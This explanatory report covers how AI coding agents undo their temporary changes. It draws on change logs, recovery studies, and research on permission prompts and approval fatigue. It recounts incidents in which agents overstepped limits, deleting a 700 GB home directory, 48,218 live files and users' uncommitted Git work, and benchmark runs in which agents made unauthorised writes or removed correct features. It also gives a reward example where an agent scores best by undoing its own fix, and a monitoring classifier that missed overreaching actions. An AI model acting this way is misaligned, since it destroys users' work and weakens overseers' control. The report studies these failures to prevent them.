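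The system would handle only part of the database example. If the agent worked inside the container, the system would restore the scratch scripts and the library, but not the firewall rule, which is on the developer's own computer. The prototype's proxy supports only database changes made in the query language SQL, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the same remote data, which isn't true of a shared test server.

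Restoring a Planarian statepoint also undoes everything at once, including the corrected code. But Planarian can fork a statepoint into a separate copy of the container. An agent could do all its debugging in the copy, discard it, and apply only the fix to the original. The local temporary changes would then need no cleanup. A fork doesn't copy the remote database, though, unless the database itself supports branches.

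### Saved values compared with reconstructed ones

An agent without a record has to reconstruct the old state from what it remembers or can infer. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) measured how well that works for changes to an agent itself. They edited the instructions of an airline customer-service agent, undid the edit, and measured the share of test tasks on which the agent's pass or fail result was the same as before. Even without any change, the agent's results match between runs on only 95% of these tasks, because its answers vary. Restoring the saved copy of the instructions also gave a 95% match.

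The two researchers then hid the old instructions and had a model try to undo the change. Its three attempts agreed with the original agent 75%, 83% and 90% of the time, on tasks where the unchanged agent agreed with itself 98% of the time. On average, the reconstructed versions fell 16 percentage points short of that baseline.

This test covered only long written instructions, and the three attempts were close rewrites of one another. Agents may reconstruct simple settings more reliably, because a setting such as "30 seconds" is easier to remember or look up than a page of text. But a version number that is slightly wrong may not work at all, while a page of instructions usually still works with small errors.

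Wang and Qi also found that the edits, while in effect, altered the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond the normal variation between runs. Restoring the instructions did not change those outcomes, just as restoring the server's limit does not affect connections that have already ended.

#### Records that don't match the facts

A record of changes helps only if it is accurate. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they had saved a wrong entry in a task such as filling in a weekly plan. At 319 such points, the researchers edited the agent's history but left the wrong entry in place, then had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue the task. They scored each model by the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that it got right.

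| History that the model received | Entries it got right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Edited to show that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a true note that names the error and the correct value | 66% |

The false history contained the correct value, but the models did worse with it than with no edit. They may have treated an entry as finished once the history showed it as done, but this doesn't explain the losses on other entries. The true note revealed the answer, so its advantage isn't due only to honesty. It also came as a message from the user rather than as part of the agent's own actions.

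In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database change had really happened and whether the agent received a success or a failure message. When the change had not happened, a false success message cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%. When it had happened, a false failure message cut that share from 49% to 38%. Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated a change that had already gone through. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, the model added the row again in 51% of runs after the false failure message, compared with 4% after the true success message.

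An agent should mark a change as reverted in the change log only after it has read the setting and found the baseline value. The harness should leave the log intact when it shortens a long conversation. A summary such as "tested the firewall and restored it" would do harm if the firewall rule were still off.

Agents do make mistakes of this kind without any tampering. In 393 of the 1,074 source runs in the first experiment that the agent had declared finished, it had left a wrong value in place, and its own confirmation message correctly showed that value as saved. Confirming that a write succeeded therefore does not replace comparing the result with *B*.

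#### Whether agents look again

In step 3 of the procedure, the agent rereads an item it has already seen. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this when nobody tells them that something has changed. In one task, an agent booked a clinic appointment, and the software moved the session elsewhere after the agent had read its location. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 cases when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. When the page reminded it to check and linked to the source, it booked correctly in 2 of 16 cases and followed the link in only one. When the page displayed the current location, it booked correctly in 15 of 16.

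An earlier version of the clinic test showed an even larger difference. None of the 10 bookings made without the current location were correct, and all 10 made with it were. But that version did not meet a condition the researchers had set in advance for claiming an effect, and they treat it only as the reason for running the later test.

The result depends on the model and the task. When the agent had to approve insurance claims and the policy limit changed midway, Opus 5 reread the policy unprompted and approved the right amount in 10 of 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in 1 of 10, and in 9 of 10 when the page showed the current policy again. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have encouraged Opus 5 to check.

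These agents were acting on a changed value rather than reverting one, so the failure rates may not carry over to cleanup. Still, a reminder to check did little in the clinic task, while displaying the value nearly solved the problem. When a cleanup task ends, a harness could likewise read every item in the change log and show the agent *B*, *A* and *C* side by side.

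## Reverting without asking

An agent that reverts its temporary changes without asking takes none of the user's attention. In the database example, the developer would come back to a passing test, a working firewall rule and a project without scratch scripts. The agent can also do this when nobody is there to answer a question or read a report.

One leftover script is harmless, but a developer who runs several agents all day can end up with gigabytes of abandoned files. SE-ML's *Cleanup & Hygiene*, part of a guide to working with coding agents, adds that leftover code makes later work harder because it hides which parts of a project are still in use.

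### Cleanup as the last phase of a task

SE-ML recommends planning the cleanup from the start and treating a task as unfinished until the cleanup is done. The agent removes leftovers after each step, cleans up more broadly at the end of the task, and periodically clears out what has built up across the project.

Explicitly asking for cleanup probably helps. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put obsolete code back into working software projects, which broke some of the tests. Three models deleted 50–70% of this code on average when the instructions asked them to clean up old code, but 22–37% when the instructions asked only for a repair. The code came from the projects' own past, so agents may behave differently with files they have just created.

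For an agent that keeps a change log, the last phase could go like this:

1. Stop every program the agent started, so that none of them is still using a file or writing a new one.
2. Go through the log from the newest entry to the oldest and revert each change, comparing the current value with the logged ones first.
3. Run the user's test again.
4. If the test now fails, reapply the reverted changes one at a time to find out which one the fix needs.
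5. List in the final message what the agent reverted and what it left.

Step 3 is easy to skip because the test has already passed. But it passed with the new library installed and the firewall rule off, and the developer will use the machine with the old library and the rule on. SE-ML also warns that cleanup can hide real failures. Removing a failing test removes a warning, so the guide tells agents not to do this without explicit authorisation.

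### When the cleanup deletes the wrong files

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, while an agent was building a tool to clean up after other agents. Guillemot (2026) writes in *Bad news* that agents kept filling his disk by leaving gigabytes of data in /tmp, the system's folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a way to give each agent its own part of /tmp and empty it later. The model pointed out that an agent left open for a week could lose files it was still using, and wrote a script to detect running agents.

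Guillemot found the script too complicated. The model then started an unrequested critical review of its own design. The review triggered a safety filter twice, and the software switched first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside /tmp can point to a folder somewhere else, so deleting through the link destroys the data there. It wrote a "safe" deletion script meant to work only inside /tmp, and tested it on the home directory.

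Accounts of the next step differ. Guillemot wrote that the script simply didn't work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the safeguard did recognise the home directory as dangerous to delete. But the test then cleaned up after itself, and the cleanup step used the same variable name as the test. A made-up script shows how this can happen:

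```
target=$(mktemp -d)        # the test's own scratch folder
target="$HOME"             # name reused for the protected folder
guard_refuses "$target"    # the test passes
rm -rf "$target"           # cleanup, meant for the scratch folder
```

Guillemot stopped the deletion too late. Tom's Hardware reports that he lost 700 GB, including a week's work. Only the /tmp folder survived. He recovered most of the data from copies on GitHub and by having another agent, Codex, piece together fragments from the disk. Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger model might have caught the mistake, but nobody seems to have tested this. On either account, the agent aimed a deletion command at real data to show that nothing would happen. It could have tested the safeguard just as well on a throwaway folder standing in for the home directory.

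Other agents have made similar mistakes with variables. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), described a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which would have limited what it could reach.

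In the forum thread *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a developer reports that an agent set `TMPDIR`, a variable other programs also use, to its scratch folder and deleted that folder after its tests. Within about 15 seconds, the whole project had disappeared. Staff at Cursor, whose software had run earlier in the same terminal, blamed the agent's deletion command. The developer still couldn't explain how a command aimed at a scratch folder could have deleted the project.

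An agent can also misjudge what it has created. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* retells a user's post from August 2026. The agent believed it had saved a backup in the wrong place and tried to remove the copy. It deleted the user's profile folder instead, because the path was written in a form it didn't expect on a Windows machine.

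### The 48,218 files behind the links

Deleting through a link, the danger that Opus 4.8 had noticed, caused a larger loss in September 2026. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent was told to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing, which meant first removing the old one.

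The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live project. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script and included a safeguard for the junctions, but it didn't cover folders nested below them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were live.

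The instruction to leave the originals alone didn't protect them, because the script reached them from inside the copy. The deletion also destroyed most of the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't restore the files' contents, and the developer had no copy on another machine. The agent reported the damage at once, in a message that began by telling the developer to stop and read.

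Both articles rely on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. The other incidents also come mainly from people describing their own losses, so they can't be used to estimate how often cleanups go wrong. They do show which precautions would have helped. An agent can delete files by the exact paths in its change log instead of emptying a folder or relying on a variable. It can also refuse to follow links, and list what a command would delete before running it. In the mirror case, the list would have shown 55,550 files where the agent expected about 7,300.

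### When the agent undoes somebody else's work

An agent can clean up the right file and still destroy work in it. The clearest reports come from Cursor users and involve Git, which developers use to save snapshots of a project, called commits. A developer may work for hours between commits, and Git normally has no copy of that uncommitted work.

The last commit is therefore often not the baseline. If the developer saved a commit at 9:00, edited a file until 14:00 and then started the agent, the baseline is the file as it stood at 14:00. But Git's undo commands return to what Git has stored:

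| Command | What it does | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| `git restore` or `git checkout HEAD --`, with a filename | Puts the file back to a version stored in Git | All uncommitted edits in that file, whoever made them |
| `git reset --hard` | Puts every file that Git tracks back to the last commit | All uncommitted edits to those files |
| `git clean` | Deletes files that Git doesn't track | New files that nobody has committed yet |

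In *Bug Report*, a user had asked for a setting that would disable commits to GitHub. The agent edited several files without asking, then tried to revert them with `git checkout HEAD --`. It didn't check for uncommitted work first, so the command also overwrote any other changes in those files. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a Cursor staff member confirmed that the agent had removed a user's uncommitted changes, and called this a known issue. The suggested workarounds were to approve each command by hand, to commit before giving the agent any Git-related task, and to add a rule against destructive Git commands, though the staff member said such a rule was no guarantee.

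The damage can be larger when several agents share a folder. The user report *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* describes helper agents that overwrote each other's edits during a large restructuring. To recover, the agent reportedly ran `git reset --hard` and a `git clean`-style cleanup, which deleted earlier uncommitted work and some files that had never been in Git. It then began recreating the lost work without first asking the user to save anything.

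An agent can also try to revert somebody else's edits because it mistakes them for its own. According to *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, GPT-5.2 in Cursor had begun to compare the project with its Git history at the end of almost every task. When it found edits by the user or another agent, it assumed it had made them by accident and tried to revert them. This is one user's report, and Cursor's staff replied that they hadn't seen the behaviour before. But we would expect it from an agent that compares files without a record of its own changes. A change log would have shown that the edits weren't the agent's. OpenAI's instructions for Codex also forbid it to revert changes it didn't make.

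An agent can also rely on an outdated document to decide what the correct state is. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the old instructions, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code to fit the old instructions, and Codex CLI stopped doing so when the researchers added one sentence that made agents follow the code. The agents were adding to a project rather than cleaning up, but a cleanup that relied on the same file could restore a state the developers had abandoned.

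### When the agent undoes a change the user wanted

The agent may also revert its own change correctly and completely when the user wanted to keep it. No published incident appears to clearly show this happening during a cleanup, perhaps partly because such mistakes are hard to recognise. A user who finds the old library installed may assume that the agent never upgraded it.

The closest evidence comes from tests of coding agents. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined agents that wrote the right code at some point but still failed the task. In five cases, an intermediate edit matched the official solution except for spacing. All five edits passed the full set of tests when the researchers submitted them, but the agents had spoiled or overwritten them with later edits. The paper suggests saving each intermediate edit that passes the tests, which would have preserved all five.

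In theory, training could cause such mistakes by penalising an agent for departing from a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such an agent may undo even the result it was supposed to achieve. This is the unwanted kind of offsetting, as when an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back.

Suppose the debugging agent earns 10 points when the connection test first passes, and loses 1 point for every step at which the code differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The agent corrects the code with *n* steps left. If it keeps the correction, it scores 10 − *n*, which is −10 with 20 steps left. If it puts the old mistake back after one step, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. The agent therefore scores highest by passing the test and then breaking the code again.

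One remedy is to give the reward only if the test still passes at the end, and to make it larger than the total penalty. Another is to compare each step with doing nothing from the *current* state. The agent then loses 1 point, only once, for correcting the code, for a total of 9. Undoing the correction would lose it another point, for a total of 8, so it keeps the correction. But the penalty is the same for switching the firewall rule back on, so the agent also leaves the rule off, because restoring it would lose a point and earn nothing.

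Developers don't usually train language-model agents with such a penalty. But an agent could behave similarly if it followed an instruction like "leave everything as you found it" literally, or if an automatic check counted every difference from the baseline as a fault. In practice, whether an agent undoes wanted changes depends mostly on how well it judges what to remove.

### How well agents judge what to remove

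*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested whether agents leave correct work alone. Wynter used 30 proposed code changes, each adding a small feature to an open-source project, planted defects in 25 and left 5 correct. Three Claude models worked on each change five times, with instructions to review it against the project's conventions, fix any problems it introduced and keep their edits minimal. A feature counted as removed if the agent deleted or emptied a file that the change had added, or reversed a renaming that was the point of the change.

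| Model | Correct changes: unnecessary code edits | Correct changes: feature removed | Defective changes: feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 16 of 25 runs | 0 of 25 | 13 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 31 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 44 of 125 |

When the change was correct, Fable 5.1, the largest of the three, edited the code needlessly in 20 runs and removed the feature in the other 5. Deleting the new file was often the shortest way to remove a defect when there was one. Wynter suggests that agents read an instruction to fix any problems as a sign that problems exist. A cleanup instruction may have the same effect on an agent that has left nothing behind.

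The 5 removals are weak evidence about how common the error is. The study had only five correct changes with five runs each, so a single change could account for all five removals. The agents also had no tools for building or testing the code. Wynter's company sells a checker that the study found helpful. One of its checks, which reports missing files, made a clear difference to agents that were already receiving the checker's other findings. With this check on, Fable 5.1 removed the feature in none of the 125 runs on defective changes, compared with 17 when it was off. This suggests that a harness could check cleanup by comparing the agent's deletions with the list of files that belong to the requested result.

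Agents also struggle when there really is something to remove. *RepoClean* has 200 tasks from 34 Python projects, and the average task requires deleting 257 lines across 16 files. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average, but all the tests passed afterwards in only 23% of tasks. Every model broke something that had worked. This happened in 115 of the 791 runs that started with at least one group of tests passing, and in 72 of those 115 the agent also repaired something.

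An agent's own tests may not reveal the mistake. In one of these tasks, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the current version of the program still needed. It then wrote a test to confirm that the function was gone, and the test passed.

The obsolete code in these tasks had once been part of the project, and the researchers removed the history that would have identified it. An agent that keeps a change log can clean up after itself much more easily. The 23% figure therefore applies better to agents that have lost track of what they added.

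In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the lines that make a program record what it is doing, which are closer to debugging leftovers. They collected 387 real cases in which developers had removed such lines, then gave agents the old file and a description of the goal that didn't specify which lines to remove. Across eight combinations of agent and model, only 11–20% of the results removed exactly what the developers had removed and left all other code alone. The agents removed too much logging code in 50–65% of tasks and missed some in 39–54%.

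The developers' choice isn't the only reasonable one, so not every difference from it is an error. Only 20 of the 735 removals that the researchers verified by hand were mainly to clear out temporary debugging lines. The most useful extra information was the developers' explanation of the change, in their commit messages and discussions. This supports keeping a reason in every entry of the change log, such as "print the full error message" for an added line of code.

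When agents judge their own finished work, they remove less needed code than a test-based cleanup does, but they also miss more unneeded code. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each block of their patches and dropped the blocks they couldn't justify. About 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all unneeded blocks. The researchers also tried removing every block that the available tests could do without. This removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their task, compared with about 2% when the models used their own judgement. Most of the wrongly removed code did something that no available test checked. Rerunning the test after a cleanup is therefore worthwhile, but a pass doesn't prove that the agent removed only leftovers.

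### Going back through the screen

Some agents click and type in ordinary programs, as a person would. They often have no command that restores an old value, so they have to get back to the earlier state through menus and windows. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this.

The researchers took runs in which an agent had completed a task, chose a point in the middle, and had an agent continue from there until it went wrong. They gave the agent up to ten actions to get back to the chosen point, then replayed the remaining actions of the original run. They counted the restoration as successful only if the replay completed the task and the screen matched the earlier one. They added the replay because a screen can look right while a hidden setting is wrong.

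Agents rarely restored the earlier state without being asked. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the test, did so in under 1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also performed poorly. When the researchers told the agents to restore it, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average, but no model came close to succeeding every time. The published comparison doesn't include these models' successors.

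A failed restoration can also mislead the agent afterwards. In one example, an agent whose task was to change a document's font tried to go back. A terminal window then covered the list of fonts, but the agent began scrolling as if the list were still open. Rereading a restored value is therefore just as important when the agent works through menus.

### When an agent can safely revert without asking

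The errors suggest five conditions, and reverting unasked is reasonably safe when a change meets all of them:

- **The agent made the change and can show it.** The change log lists the exact file or setting. If the agent merely finds something that looks like a leftover, it should leave it alone.
- **Nobody has changed the item since.** The current value is still the one the agent set.
- **Nobody else depends on it.** This rules out most settings on shared systems, where a matching value doesn't show whether a colleague has started to rely on it.
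- **The requested result works without it.** The agent has rerun the user's test after the revert, and the request gives no sign that the user wanted the change for its own sake.
- **The revert can itself be undone.** The agent moves files to a recoverable trash folder instead of erasing them, and keeps the values it replaces.

The last condition limits the damage when the agent is wrong about one of the others. After losing the project in the `TMPDIR` case, the developer replaced the ordinary deletion command with one that moves files to the trash. The same precaution would have made several of the other losses recoverable, provided the disk had room.

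In the database example, the two scratch scripts and the firewall rule normally meet all five conditions. The server's limit fails the third, and the library may fail the fourth.

Some developers require agents to ask in more cases. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* prints safety instructions for its agent, OpenDev, that require the user's confirmation before the agent deletes files, stops processes, or removes or downgrades packages. The agent must also investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, since they may be the user's unfinished work. Taken literally, the rule on deletion would make the agent ask about its own scratch scripts. This protects against the worst incidents, but it gives up the main advantage of automatic cleanup where a mistake would matter least.

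A short notice keeps most of that advantage. For the two scripts and the firewall rule, the agent could write: "I moved my two scratch scripts to the trash and switched the firewall rule db-out back on." The developer doesn't have to answer, so the agent doesn't have to wait. If the connection fails the next day, the developer knows that the agent changed the firewall. But a notice can't restore anything. The developer who lost 48,218 files learned of it immediately, from a frank and detailed message, and still had no copy to restore.

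## Asking the user before reverting

An agent can normally revert the scratch scripts and the firewall rule without asking. The change to the shared server's limit fails one of the conditions for this, and the change to the library may too, so the agent can stop and ask the developer about those two. A good question takes only seconds to answer, but each one leaves the developer with less attention for the next.

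### What a question can settle

The agent should first find out whatever it can on its own, such as whether the fix works with the old library. But it can't test what the developer prefers. They may, for example, want to avoid new versions just before a release.

The developer may not know the answer for the server's limit either and may have to ask colleagues. If the developer quickly says "yes", the agent is authorised to restore the old limit, but restoring it may still be unsafe.

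A user's answer also covers only what the agent's question described. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project kept in Git. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

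Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks an agent's riskier actions and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's authorisation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as consent. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. An agent told "yes, clean up" could make the same mistake, so it should apply that answer only to the items and values listed in its question.

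### What a question costs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, which took them 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action.

They had nothing else to do, though, whereas a developer who has started on other work must also recall what the agent was doing. Temporary changes stay in place until the developer answers, so the agent should revert everything that needs no answer, such as the firewall rule, before it asks about the rest.

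Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the participants requested, and the group approved 40.3% of these anyway. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 people allowed a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of them also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is the action closest to a mistaken cleanup.

People were no stricter when they were asked fewer questions. Participants in another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They then saw an average of 10.9 questions instead of 18, and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison is uneven, because participants who had chosen "never" for a kind of action did not see questions about it.

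### How often people approve without looking

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe to approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But many users have arranged to see fewer of them. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands.

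A controlled experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

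Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from tracking the same person. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and the company was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from habituation.

These results apply only partly to cleanup questions. A developer may see hundreds of permission prompts a day, each of which holds up the work until they approve it. A cleanup question might come once per task, when the work is already done. In that respect it is more like a plan that the agent presents for approval, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But a plan describes the result the user wants, which is more interesting than a library's version number. The approval rate for cleanup questions could be anywhere between the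 rates for permission prompts and plans, and nobody appears to have published it.

Attention may also decline on decisions that take longer, such as code reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents' changes did not get smaller, so easier reviews don't seem to explain the rise. Reviewers may have learned that most of the agents' code was acceptable, but even then they would be less likely to catch an unusual mistake.

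*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works for mistakes that users can see while the agent is working, but it doesn't help with a setting that the agent changed an hour ago and has not mentioned since.

### What doctors do with alerts

Hospitals have dealt with the same problem for decades. Their prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, and doctors can override the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings. The earlier studies it cites report rates between 58% and 96%.

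Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for the cause of alert fatigue in three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts and typically about 19% of reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine. Those who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

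The researchers followed six new reminders and found no decline in acceptance over the following months. This suggests that clinicians respond less because they get too many alerts at once and too many repeats, rather than because an alert has been in use for a while. But six reminders is a small sample, and the other results are correlations.

An override can also be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may know a reason it doesn't apply. The override rates are therefore a poor guide to how many cleanup questions a developer would answer badly. The finding on repeats is more useful. If the developer has decided to keep the new library, the agent should mark the entry as "kept" in the change log and not raise it again that afternoon.

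Doctors who override an alert and developers who approve a command both choose the answer that lets them keep working. A tired developer will probably answer a cleanup question the same way, so an agent should word the question so that a hasty answer does no lasting harm.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Asking the user helps only if the agent notices when it needs to ask. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, tests this with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. All 11 models were told to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, and 45 of the tasks contained ambiguous requests. In one of these, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject.

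In 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks, the agent changed or sent something without asking. In 56.8% it asked a question that distinguished between the candidates, and in the remaining runs it did neither. The rate of acting without asking ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Across all tasks, including those with clear requests, 15.2% of runs had unauthorised writes, meaning changes that the user's request did not cover.

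Agents acted without asking in only 10.6% of runs when the ambiguous item stood alone, but in 76.1% when it belonged to a larger structure, such as an email thread or a series of meetings. Software settings often resemble the harder case, since a library has other libraries that depend on it and a server has several users.

Gemini 3.1 Pro acted without asking least often, but it also asked the most unnecessary questions. It stopped to ask in 17.3% of the tasks with clear requests, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash acted without asking in 40.0% of the ambiguous tasks. The researchers then tried two extra instructions on 115 of the tasks. One told the agent to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. The other told it to list all its intended changes before making them.

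| Model | Measure | No extra instruction | Ask first | List changes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Runs with unauthorised writes | 18.3% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| | Tasks completed | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Runs with unauthorised writes | 25.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| | Tasks completed | 93.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Runs with unauthorised writes | 24.3% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
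| | Tasks completed | 97.4% | 84.3% | 95.7% |

Asking first reduced unauthorised writes by 52–71% but lowered task completion by 13–17 points. Much of that drop is probably because the benchmark doesn't simulate the user's reply, so an agent that stops to ask can't finish. With a real user, asking would mainly delay the task. Listing the changes first lowered task completion less, but the reduction in unauthorised writes was statistically clear only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

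SABench contains no cleanup tasks, and developers have since released newer models. People also disagree about which tasks are ambiguous. Independent judges agreed that a question was necessary in 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks on which they reached a majority. The agents in SABench had an explicit instruction to ask, so an agent told only to fix a test would probably ask less often.

### Asking before the change or at the end

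Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses value as a task proceeds. They removed a piece of information from the task's instructions and supplied it after the agent had taken a set share of the expected steps. The table shows the share of short tasks with several software tools that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

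| When the agent received the missing information | Information about the goal | Information about an input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Each column is based on fewer than 30 combinations of task and model, and the pattern was weaker elsewhere. On code-repair tasks, which are closer to the database example, information about the goal still helped when it came after 90% of the steps. Agents solved 86% of the tasks when they received it after 10% of the steps, 71% when they received it after 90%, and 46% when they never received it.

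To explain the decline, Gulati and colleagues propose a simple upper limit. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of an answer at step *t*, and *C*(*t*) the share of the steps so far that depend on the missing information. Then

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

Suppose the agent has taken 20 steps, and in 15 of them it wrote or tested code for the new library. *C* is then 0.75, so an answer about which library to use has at most a quarter of its original value. The agent should have asked before it wrote the fix. It can wait until the end to ask whether the developer wants to keep a scratch script, because no later step depends on the answer.

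The formula covers the agent's own wasted work but not the effect on colleagues, which is the main reason to ask before changing the server's limit.

However, asking before every change would be far too much. An agent may test a dozen possible causes, most of them for a few seconds, and it doesn't yet know which changes will still be in place when it finishes. It makes sense to ask early about changes that affect other people or determine how the agent writes the fix, while questions about the others can wait.

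Users may also prefer to be asked for confirmation during a task rather than once at the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants had this preference. That experiment was about checking the agent's work in general, not about cleanup.

The agents that Gulati and colleagues tested asked the user late or not at all when left to decide for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, on average after 43% of its steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of 100, on average after 50% of its steps, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked in its 100 sessions.

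### One question per item or one list

An agent with several questions left at the end can ask them one by one or in a single list. No published study seems to compare the two for cleanup. In the clinics, clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, which favours a single interruption with few items.

The list should contain only the items that need a decision. If the agent asks about all four changes in the example, the developer has to read past two scripts and a firewall rule to reach the server's limit. If the agent has already dealt with those three, two questions remain.

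Even in a list, the library and the server each need their own answer, because the two changes are unrelated and the developer may well want to keep one and undo the other. A single "yes to all" would be fine for ten scratch files.

A refusal can be just as unclear as a blanket approval. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the developer answers "no" to a change on the test server, they may mean "not during the import" or "never touch that server". The agent should find out which before it tries a similar change to another setting.

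They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. Yan suggests using such a pattern to propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For instance, after the developer has agreed five times to delete scratch scripts, the agent could offer to stop asking about files it created. A tired user might approve the rule just as automatically, so it should cover only changes that are easy to undo.

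### What happens if nobody answers

Every question needs an outcome for the case in which no answer comes. Some familiar systems handle this in different ways:

| Question | If nobody answers | Reason for this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Windows asks whether to keep a new screen resolution | The old resolution returns after 15 seconds | The user may be unable to see the dialog |
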